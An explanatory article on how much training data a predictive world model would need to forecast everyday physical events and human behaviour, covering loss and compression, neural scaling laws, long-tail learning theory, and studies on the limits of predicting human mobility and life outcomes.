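# How much data a machine needs to predict everyday life and human behaviour

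## What would the system have to predict, and when is it good enough?

A predictive model, or world model, is a system that gives probabilities for what happens next, given what it has observed and, where relevant, what someone does. Engineers have long written such models by hand for narrow purposes, such as forecasting the weather, but a model of everyday life has to learn patterns from records such as text, video, robot logs, and the traces people leave when they shop or travel. Software assistants and household robots need some form of this model because they choose actions based on what is likely to follow. Everyday human behaviour here means what ordinary people do, say and choose in homes, streets, shops and workplaces. Whether enough data exists to train such a model depends on what it must predict about that behaviour and how many mistakes its users can tolerate.

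Researchers disagree about what counts as a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term to any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. A robotics survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), is stricter and requires a system to predict how the robot's actions would change the future, not just generate plausible video of it. The broader definition suits a question about data because most existing records show what happened but not the commands or muscle movements behind it. Neither definition requires a complete copy of reality. According to another survey, *World Models* (2026), the model has to be simple enough to run and rich enough to act on.

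### A hand and a hot pan

Suppose a woman is frying onions in a steel pan when her phone rings in the next room, and she reaches for the handle with a bare hand. A robot standing beside her would have to predict how the objects will behave: the pan slides if pulled, the oil spills if the pan tilts, and the handle burns even though it looks like a cold one. It would also have to predict what she does next, which might be to grip the handle, stop short or pick up a cloth. It would need some idea of what she wants. If she means to take the pan off the heat and answer the phone, she will welcome a helper turning down the burner but may resent one who takes her dinner away. The robot would also have to know what is customary, for instance that a helper calls out "hot!" and grabs her wrist only if she is about to be burned.

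These predictions depend on each other. How hot the handle is affects what she does in the next second, and whether she lets go affects where the oil goes.

An earlier scheme comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) divides common sense into intuitive physics (how the physical world works), intuitive psychology (people's motives and behaviour) and the common facts that an average adult knows. It has no separate category for custom. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2023) has a longer list, which includes custom under social common sense, alongside knowledge of events, time and number.

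Gunning also pointed out that common sense is hard to learn from writing, because people leave most of it unsaid as too obvious to state. The Cyc project spent some 35 years writing such knowledge down by hand as logical statements, but Gunning judged the result too brittle to be generally useful. The concept paper proposed two systems that would learn it instead. One would read the web like a research librarian. The other would learn from experience like a child, and researchers would test it against what infants master in their first 18 months: that objects hold together, move along continuous paths, and start moving only when something touches them. Psychologists find out what infants know by showing them impossible events and watching for surprise. Gunning wanted the machine to produce a surprise signal too, so that researchers could compare it directly with the infants' surprise.

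Predictions of this kind are only part of common sense. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as an ability to use everyday knowledge for practical ends, and argue that a vast store of obvious facts is not enough for it. They say people get through most of the day on routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts. So a system has to handle the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common, such as a handle coming off or a caller turning out to be the fire brigade. A record of a thousand uneventful dinners covers few of these situations.

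### Prediction as a training task

The basic training method is the same for a sentence and for a scene. The model receives part of a record and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and then a training program corrects it.

With text, software first splits the record into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In the training procedure that Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model starts with random internal settings, called weights. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then checks which token came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Through these adjustments over a very large body of text, the model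 learns grammar, facts and, to some extent, how events unfold. Training on video works in a similar way, and nobody has to label the footage because the later frames contain the right answer.

The size of each correction depends on the loss, a number for how wrong the predictions are. For a single prediction the cost in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a model watching the kitchen gives 0.60 to the cloth, 0.25 to the bare-handed grip and 0.15 to the hand pulling back, and the woman grips the handle. The cost is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, since 0.25 is a half of a half and each halving costs one bit. Had she taken the cloth, the cost would have been about 0.74 bits. A probability of 0.01 for the true outcome costs 6.6 bits, and full confidence in the right answer costs nothing. The loss over a record of *T* tokens is the average:

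loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token *t*, given all earlier tokens)

A model minimises its average loss on this measure by giving each outcome its true probability. If people in her position grip the bare handle a quarter of the time, the model's best answer is 0.25. A model that has the three probabilities above exactly right still has an average loss of about 1.35 bits. This is its irreducible loss, and more data can't reduce it unless the model can also observe something new, such as the temperature of the steel.

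Greene shows that the total loss on a record, in bits, is the smallest number of bits in which a computer could store it exactly, provided that the reader has the same model. Predicting well and compressing well are therefore the same skill. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a compressor on a very large body of data and then using what it has learned. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so an average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options.

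This broad first stage is pretraining. It is followed by post-training, a set of narrower stages that fit the model to its tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the main one, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of that, so two systems with equal loss can differ a good deal in what they can do. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect among reasoning models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Even where the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same, a combined score of capabilities rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best such models (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%).

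A second reason why a low loss does not settle whether a model is good enough is that small improvements on many routine predictions can reduce the loss more than a large improvement on a rare but important one. Suppose a model makes a thousand predictions in a kitchen. In 999 of them nothing much happens, as when the wall stays where it is or the light stays on. The other is whether a bare hand will burn on a hot handle, and it does. The model gave each routine outcome a probability of 0.99 and the burn 0.001. Learning about hot handles and raising the burn's probability to 0.5 would reduce the total loss by about 9 bits. Learning nothing about handles but raising each routine probability to 0.999 would reduce it by about 13 bits, so training that minimises average loss favours the routine predictions.

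Zhu proposes judging a model by the decisions it supports. A model's internal summary of what it has observed is "control sufficient" if an agent using only the summary can do as well as one with the full history. The summary can omit the wallpaper, for example, but must include how hot the handle is. How easy a summary is to predict doesn't show whether it is control sufficient. Zhu gives the extreme example of a summary that never changes, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

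Decisions also require a different kind of prediction. An agent deciding whether to turn down the burner needs *p*(next observation, given the past and this action). A model trained only by watching instead estimates *p*(next observation, given past observations), which averages over whatever the people in its data happened to do.

### Three standards

How good the predictions must be depends on the decisions they are used for, and therefore on the job. "Sufficient for general intelligence" can mean competence at computer work, physical work or dealing with people.

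Computer work covers whatever a person does through a screen, such as programming, accounts, research and correspondence. The system must predict what a command will return, how a page will change after a click, and whether a piece of code will pass its tests. Computers already store most of this information as exact symbols. The system can also often try a step, read the result, and, if it predicted poorly, undo the step and try again.

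Some physical mistakes, such as spilling oil, cannot be undone. For physical work, the system must predict weight, friction, heat and how things give under pressure, much of which a camera cannot see. It must make these predictions for its own arms and grippers, and quickly enough to act on them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly.

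To deal with people, the system must predict what they want, what they believe, what customs they follow and how they will react to the system itself. Often several reactions are reasonable, so the best forecast assigns a probability to each, fitted to this woman in this kitchen rather than to the average cook. A system can be much worse at this than at answering factual questions. When Bian and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it answered 94% of a set of easy science questions correctly but only 62% of questions about social situations, where people score about 87%. Part of that gap arose because the model replied to 13 of the 100 social questions that it had too little information, and the researchers marked those replies wrong. The model is long out of date, but its scores show why success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another.

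Many jobs mix all three. A home carer, for example, lifts people, reassures them and fills in forms. Keeping the standards separate is still useful, because a data source can supply plenty of what one standard requires and almost nothing useful for another.

Most proposals set the bar by comparing the system with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten faculties. Their list covers all three standards, since it counts computer control and motor movements among a system's outputs and treats social cognition as a separate faculty. They think a system that beats the median adult on every faculty is likely to do well in many real situations.

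Ranking a system against people is a loose test for everyday life. Nearly every adult can carry a hot pan across a kitchen, so the median person is close to perfect and even a small shortfall matters. A robot that makes a thousand movements a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes one mistake a day, which could be spilling hot oil. Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of separate faculties cannot replace trials of the whole system in the setting where it will work. For the physical and social standards, a limit on the rate of serious mistakes in such trials is more useful than a ranking. It is also harder to meet with data, because the mistakes tend to happen in situations that the data seldom contains.

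### Words, hours, bytes and tokens

Writers on the subject measure text in words or tokens, recordings in hours, and storage in bytes. The conversions below are rough.

The number of tokens used to represent video varies widely between companies. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives about 100 tokens for each second of video at the default setting and about 300 at high resolution, sampling one frame a second. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, trained its Cosmos video models on 20 million hours of footage, which it counts as 9,000 trillion tokens, or 450 million an hour (125,000 a second). An unofficial estimate, *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, comes close to that total by assuming high-definition footage at 30 frames a second, with one token for each block of 8 by 8 pixels across 8 frames. It also puts a filtered collection of 100 million clips, at an assumed 30 seconds each, at about 2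 petabytes, which is the only basis for the compressed file size in the table.

| Record | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million English words | 1.3 million tokens | OpenAI: three quarters of a word per token |
| 1 hour of talk, as a transcript | 12,000 tokens | same rate, assuming 150 words a minute |
| 1 hour of talk, as sound | 115,000 tokens | Google: 32 tokens a second |
| 1 hour of video, Gemini | 0.36 to 1.08 million tokens | Google: 100 to 300 tokens a second |
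| 1 hour of video, Cosmos | 450 million tokens | NVIDIA: total tokens divided by hours |
| 1 hour of video, compressed file | 2.4 gigabytes | *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*: 2 petabytes for about 830,000 hours |
| 1 hour of high-definition video, uncompressed | 670 gigabytes | 1920 × 1080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 30 frames a second |

NVIDIA's method produces about 400 to 1,250 times as many tokens as Google's for the same hour of video. Both counts are valid, because a model's designers choose how to divide the record into tokens, balancing detail against the computing required. The number of bytes also depends on the compression method, and here it varies by a factor of almost 300. Hours are a steadier measure, but they show only how long a camera was running. At Google's fixed rate, an hour of an empty kitchen produces as many tokens as an hour of cooking, and frames taken a second apart can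 miss the moment when a hand touches hot steel and jerks back. A claim that the world's video holds so many times more data than its text can therefore be off by a factor of a thousand, even without considering what a model could learn from either.

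## How fast does prediction improve as data grows?

A model's loss, which measures its prediction error, falls as its training data grows, but each equal addition of data lowers it by less than the one before. Researchers describe this decline with a scaling law, a curve fitted to many training runs that relates loss to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used. A developer can use the curve to estimate from small runs how much data a better model would need. The same method could in principle show how many hours of recordings from kitchens and streets a model needs to predict everyday life, provided that the curve still holds for far more data than was used to fit it.

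### The formula

The best-known version splits the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from the runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent everything in the data. B/D^b, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited sample. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

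*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated the constants from more than 400 language models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The losses are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms instead of base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of those runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.285 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens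 per parameter, while the team's two other methods gave about 20. The refit also gives about 20, so its constants are safer to use.

The two sets of constants give nearly the same total loss but different estimates of how much of it more data could remove. Hoffmann's team later trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives it a loss of 1.97 nats, of which the data term is only 0.075. The original constants, unrounded, give a loss of 1.92 and a data term of 0.14, almost twice as large. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects the difficulty of estimating these constants with the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different explanations fit the same observations about equally well. The standard procedure searches from 4,500 starting combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result.

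### How researchers arrived at it

Older theory mostly predicted that error would fall in proportion to 1/√D or 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each data set, starting at around 0.1% and roughly doubling the size each time, and looked for the best model at every size. In all four areas, error followed a power law, falling in proportion to 1/D^b, but b was between 0.07 and 0.35, so error fell more slowly than the theory predicted. Better model designs reduced error at every data size but did not increase b.

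Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, credit *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) with the first formula to cover model size and data together. The version that guided the industry came a few months later from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For large models with limited data they found

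L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

The OpenAI team concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found instead that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. One reason for the difference was that the OpenAI team had planned all its runs for the same length, so a run judged partway through looked worse than one designed to end there. Many of its models were also very small. Chinchilla, a model trained to test the new advice, used the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

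Developers had been training their largest models on too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter. The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, so developers who want a small model that needs little compute to run deliberately train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### What it costs to halve the data term

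To halve B/D^b, a developer must increase the amount of data from D to D′, where (D′/D)^b = 2, so D′/D = 2^(1/b). A small difference in b can therefore make a large difference in how much data the developer needs.

| Exponent b | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Older theory | 4 times |
| 0.37 | Besiroglu and colleagues, text | 6.7 times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues, text | 12 times |
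| 0.128 | Hestness and colleagues, translation | about 225 times |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues, text | about 1,500 times |
| 0.07 | Hestness and colleagues, lowest value | about 20,000 times |
| 0.05 | Illustration | about 1 million times |

The exponents are not all comparable. The 2020 formula has no E, so its 1,500 is the factor by which data must grow to halve the entire loss, including the part that no amount of data can remove. A curve without a floor can fit a flattening trend only if its exponent is small, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.095 and 0.37.

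With the refitted constants, halving Chinchilla's data term would take 9.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and the total loss would fall by only 2%. The extra data may still be worthwhile. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the loss's distance from its lowest possible value could be more meaningful than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in the loss might markedly improve quality.

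### Power laws and log-linear fits

Some researchers fit a log-linear curve instead of a power law. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error, or raises a score, by a fixed amount, whereas under a power law it removes a fixed percentage of the remaining error. A log-linear curve appears as a straight line when only the data axis is logarithmic.

Over a short range, a power law and a log-linear fit are hard to tell apart. If a loss of 4 falls by 6.4% with the first doubling of the data, as it would with an exponent of 0.095 and no floor, then after three doublings the power law gives 3.28 and the log-linear fit gives 3.24. After ten doublings they give 2.07 and 1.45, and before the sixteenth the log-linear loss reaches zero, which is impossible for anything that can't be predicted perfectly. A log-linear trend must therefore flatten eventually, and the fit does not show where. Researchers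 have also measured curves for hand movements and road users, so it matters which form they chose and how wide a range of data they had.

### Why rare situations slow learning down

A simple model of learning shows how a long tail produces a power law. Suppose everyday life consists of separate events, numbered from the most common to the rarest, and event number k has probability c/k². The probabilities must add up to 1, so c = 6/π², or about 0.61. The most common event then makes up 61% of all events, the next 15%, and the hundredth 0.006%. The learner only memorises, so it predicts an event correctly only if it has seen that event before. Its error rate is therefore the chance that the next event is new.

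After n observations, event k has occurred n × c/k² times on average. This number is above 1 when k is below √(cn), so the learner has probably met the events up to about K = √(cn) and missed most of the rest. The events it has missed have a combined probability of

c/(K+1)² + c/(K+2)² + … ≈ c/K = √(c/n) ≈ 0.78/√n

The sharp cut-off at K is a simplification. The full sum adds up each event's probability times the chance that all n observations missed it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a formula for this sum, which is about 0.69/√n for large n. After 10,000 observations, about 0.7% of what happens is still new to the learner. Halving that share takes 40,000 observations, four times as many. Progress is slow because most new observations repeat something the learner already knows. The thousandth most common event turns up about once in 1.6 million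 observations.

Hutter (2021) worked out the general case in *Learning Curve Theory*. If the probabilities fall as 1/k^(1+s), the error falls as 1/n^(s/(1+s)). With s = 1, this is the 1/√n above. An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to s = 0.39, a heavier tail, in which rare events make up more of the total. If there were a fixed list of m equally likely events, the error would shrink exponentially, as e^(−n/m), so each halving of the error would take the same number of extra observations. A workplace with a short list of routine situations is closer to this case than a family home is.

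A robot that meets 1,000 situations a day would face seven unfamiliar ones daily at a new-event rate of 0.7%. Reducing that to one a month would take about 430 million observations in the 1/k² world, 43,000 times as many as before. If the exponent were 0.28, the same improvement would take roughly 190 million times as much data.

The learner in this model never generalises, a weakness Novikov acknowledges in his own version. A cook who has burned a hand on one steel pan does not need to try every other pan. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by replacing events with skills. It proposes that a network has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those that are most often useful, and that each needs a minimum number of examples. If the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, the loss does too, with the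 same exponent, s/(1+s), as in the model based on events.

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 kinds of puzzle. In each kind, the networks had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with s = 0.4, for which the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29. The networks learned each kind of puzzle quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

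When the same researchers compared language models of different sizes on real text, the loss on a few tokens dropped abruptly at one size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, so several skills may have contributed to each prediction. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the idea of a power-law spread of skills but concludes that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. The long tail of skills is therefore a plausible explanation of slow progress on text, but networks probably don't learn those skills one after another.

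### Where the exponents come from

A measured power law does not prove that rare situations caused it. Novikov shows that averaging over learners that improve at different speeds produces a curve of the same shape, as does a training procedure that corrects some parts of the error faster than others. Some kinds of data do not give a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data built from nested rules, for which the learning curve can be S-shaped, with slow progress until the model has enough examples to infer the rules.

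*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent result on text. It predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the measured curves for two types of model on two collections of text. So far the evidence covers only text, but if the method also worked for video or household recordings, a developer could estimate the exponent before paying for most of the data.

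Researchers still disagree about how general the exponents are. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are fixed and that the coefficients, such as B, differ between cases. In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), Lavie, Levi and Kahn instead favour the hypothesis that scaling laws reflect the structure of the data. But they note that the exponent can also change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data.

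Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, trained five types of model to read sleep stages, imagined movements and signs of abnormality from electrical recordings of the brain. The scaling exponents, which describe how fast prediction improves as data grows, varied widely between tasks and between models on the same task. An exponent measured on text is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much data a system needs to predict human behaviour.

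### One average, many abilities

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. In the puzzle experiment, the average loss fell smoothly throughout, but nobody could have used it to predict when the network would master puzzle 300. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide apparent jumps in capability.

This is a serious gap for household or care work, where a few abilities, such as recognising a hot handle, matter much more than the rest. To find out how much data an ability needs, researchers have to measure it separately at several data sizes. If the ability appears suddenly, they may have difficulty predicting it even from those measurements.

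### Beyond the measured range

The 2020 OpenAI team expected its formulas to fail. It calculated that two of them would contradict each other at around a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though it thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is past that point. For that much data, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.41 nats, below both later estimates of the floor. The comparison is rough because the teams used different text and split it into tokens differently, but it shows that a formula without a floor can give a loss too low for any model to reach.

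A fitted floor is itself an extrapolation, so adding one does not solve the problem. In the brain-recording study, 11 of the 20 fitted curves had a floor of zero, which is implausible for such noisy signals. On one data set, four models had a fitted floor of zero and the fifth had a floor of 1.25.

Short extrapolations have held up fairly well. Mauricio and colleagues fitted curves to data from at most half of their subjects, then predicted the loss with three quarters and with all of them. The typical error was below 0.1 in 17 of 20 cases, but the predictions extended to only twice as many subjects. They also cite a biology study in which the performance of single-cell models tended to level off as the data grew.

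Forecasts become less reliable the further they extend beyond the measured data. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in their results, so small and large models led to different forecasts. *Skaling* (2026) tested their formula on collections of training runs and found errors three to seven times as large for distant extrapolations as for points inside the measured range. The errors were also much larger when the fit used fewer runs. Caballero and colleagues use a more flexible formula that allows the slope to change, and it extrapolated considerably more accurately across their tests. Even so, fitting a formula cannot reveal a change of slope that lies wholly beyond the data.

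Hestness and colleagues found that a model trained on too little data does hardly better than guessing, and that the power law begins only with more data. *Neural Scaling Universality* left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data from its refit for a similar reason. A pilot collection of home recordings may also be too small to reach the power law, and its curve would then give no reliable forecast for larger collections.

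### When new data repeats old data

D in the formula counts tokens the model has not already trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their result to models trained on their data no more than once, and Caballero and colleagues give a later formula in which each further pass over the same data counts for less. New recordings can also be repetitive, whereas the 1/√n result applies when each observation is an independent draw from everything that happens. A thousand hours from one kitchen show the same pans, cook and habits, so they amount to far fewer independent draws than an hour from each of a thousand kitchens.

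In the two largest sets of brain recordings, with about 1,500 and 3,000 participants, the fitted loss depended mainly on the number of people and much less on the length of each recording. But when the researchers held the total amount of data constant, recording more people for less time usually made little difference to accuracy. The exception was with very little data, where five people recorded at length gave worse results than twelve recorded more briefly. Variety among people seems to matter most when a data set contains very few of them, as a pilot study in a handful of homes would.

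The curve also applies only to the kind of data used to measure it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was somewhat higher on those texts, but it fell almost in parallel as the models improved. All of these tests used written text, so they can't be used to estimate how much higher the loss would be if a model trained on text had to predict what happens in a kitchen.

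## How predictable are people, however much data there is?

More data can lower a model's loss only as far as the irreducible loss, and for human behaviour that floor may be high. A forecast about a person can fail through learning error, because the model has had too few examples to work out the pattern. It can also fail through irreducible error, because people who look identical in the data go on to do different things. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show that the expected squared error of any prediction is the sum of the two:

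irreducible error = average of (outcome − group mean)²

learning error = average of (prediction − group mean)²

Suppose that among children with exactly the same survey record, half have a grade average of 2 at age 15 and half have a 4. The best prediction is 3, which is wrong by one point for every child. Records of another million such children would confirm the 3 without reducing the error. Another survey question might reduce it, if the answers separated the children who get a 2 from those who get a 4.

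### Where a phone user will be in an hour

The best-known estimate of a ceiling on human predictability comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010), which used three months of mobile phone billing records for 50,000 people. The records showed the nearest tower each time someone used the phone, and a tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. The researchers divided each person's record into hours and measured its entropy, the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor could reach from the person's past locations. A typical user's record had no location for about 70% of the hours, so they extrapolated to the entropy of a complete record and dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps.

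If a typical user had moved at random among their usual towers, their location each hour would have had about 6 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among 64 equally likely places. The measured entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 2^0.8, or about 1.74, places.

A result called Fano's inequality turns this entropy into a limit on accuracy. Let Π be the share of hours in which a predictor names the right tower, and N the number of towers the person visits. Someone who has the prediction and wants the true location needs two pieces of information: whether the prediction was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 towers was the true one. Together these are worth at most the right-hand side below, so the entropy S can't be larger:

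S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

With 64 towers, an accuracy of 95% would allow at most 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59 bits of uncertainty. The record contains 0.8 bits, so no predictor can be that accurate. At 93% the two terms are 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to about 0.8, so 93% is the highest possible accuracy. When Song and colleagues repeated the calculation for each user, the results clustered tightly around 93%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

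No algorithm in the study reached 93% accuracy. A simple rule, guessing the person's most common location at that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time. It did best at night, at around 90%, and worst at lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were moving around.

The 93% also depends heavily on the length of the time step and the size of the area that counts as one place. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) used GPS data from the phones of 604 participants in a study of Copenhagen students. They argued that the ceiling must approach 100% as the time step shrinks or the areas grow, because the person will almost certainly still be in the same place at the next step. To remove this effect, they ignored how long people stayed in each place and kept only the order in which they visited places.

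| What the predictor must name | Accuracy of a simple rule | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Tower area in the next hour (Song and colleagues) | 70%, usual place for that hour | 93% |
| 1.7 km square in the next hour (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 88%, same place as now | 95.5% |
| Next different place (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 40%, most common next place | 71% |

The hourly figure is therefore high mostly because people stay where they are. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) similarly found that it is easier to predict which site a person will be on in the next time interval than which different site they will visit next.

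Moves are hard to predict partly because many of them lead somewhere new. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) used location data from more than 400 people and found that 20% to 25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before, and that people visited about 70% of places only once. A predictor that relies on one person's past locations cannot predict a place that isn't among them. The ceiling on predictability also depends on whose data is used. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) applied the same method to data from three platforms that recorded people's locations and found widely different ceilings. On Gowalla, which rewarded users for discovering places, the most common ceiling was about 40%. On BrightKite, many users recorded only one to three places, and their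 ceiling was close to 100%.

Estimated ceilings can also be too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) reports that recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, exceeded the ceiling calculated with this method. The usual way of estimating entropy misses patterns that stretch over long periods, so it treats some regular behaviour as random. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing the ceiling with the accuracy of the best existing algorithm to decide whether further work on algorithms is worthwhile. If the estimated ceiling is too low, this comparison would lead researchers to stop too soon.

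All of these ceilings apply to predictions made from location history alone. A machine that also had access to a person's calendar or messages might be able to predict a visit to the dentist.

### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

Predicting how someone's life will turn out is much harder. Researchers on the Fragile Families study followed children born in large US cities around 2000, interviewing the children, their parents and their teachers. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the study's data to run a contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost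 a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept the rest for testing.

They scored the entries by R², which is 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89). A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

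The teams used very different methods, but even the two most dissimilar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and hardly at all on the technique. This suggests that the remaining error came from the data or from the families' lives, and that a better algorithm using the same variables would have improved the predictions very little.

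Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many in which the child's grades were far above or below the winning prediction. They found three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the last survey. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl later dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement and played video games.
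- The survey had missed some circumstances. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble.
- Some answers were too coarse. A girl who chose "not very close" to describe her relationship with her mother was in a far worse situation than that lowest option conveyed.

The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions accurate. Adding many questions would also make learning harder, because each one divides the families into smaller groups with fewer examples in each. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered them only singly and in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children. Collecting more data can therefore mean adding families, which reduces learning error, or adding questions, which reduces irreducible error but can increase learning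 error. Forty interviews can't establish how much each kind of error contributed.

### Registers of whole countries

National registers cover millions of people instead of thousands. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish records of work, income and hospital visits between 2008 and 2015. The researchers wrote each event as a short sentence in an artificial language. They used the histories of 3.25 million people, excluding those set aside for testing, to train the kind of model used for text. They then adapted it to predict who among 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016.

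On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the alternatives, including life tables and recurrent networks. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that detailed data make accurate individual predictions possible, but a model scoring 0.41 still fails to predict many deaths. They examined five deaths among people the model had placed at low risk and found that two were caused by accidents, two by cancer and one by a heart attack. The study also does not show that the larger sample made the difference, since life2vec predicted another outcome, from other records, in another country.

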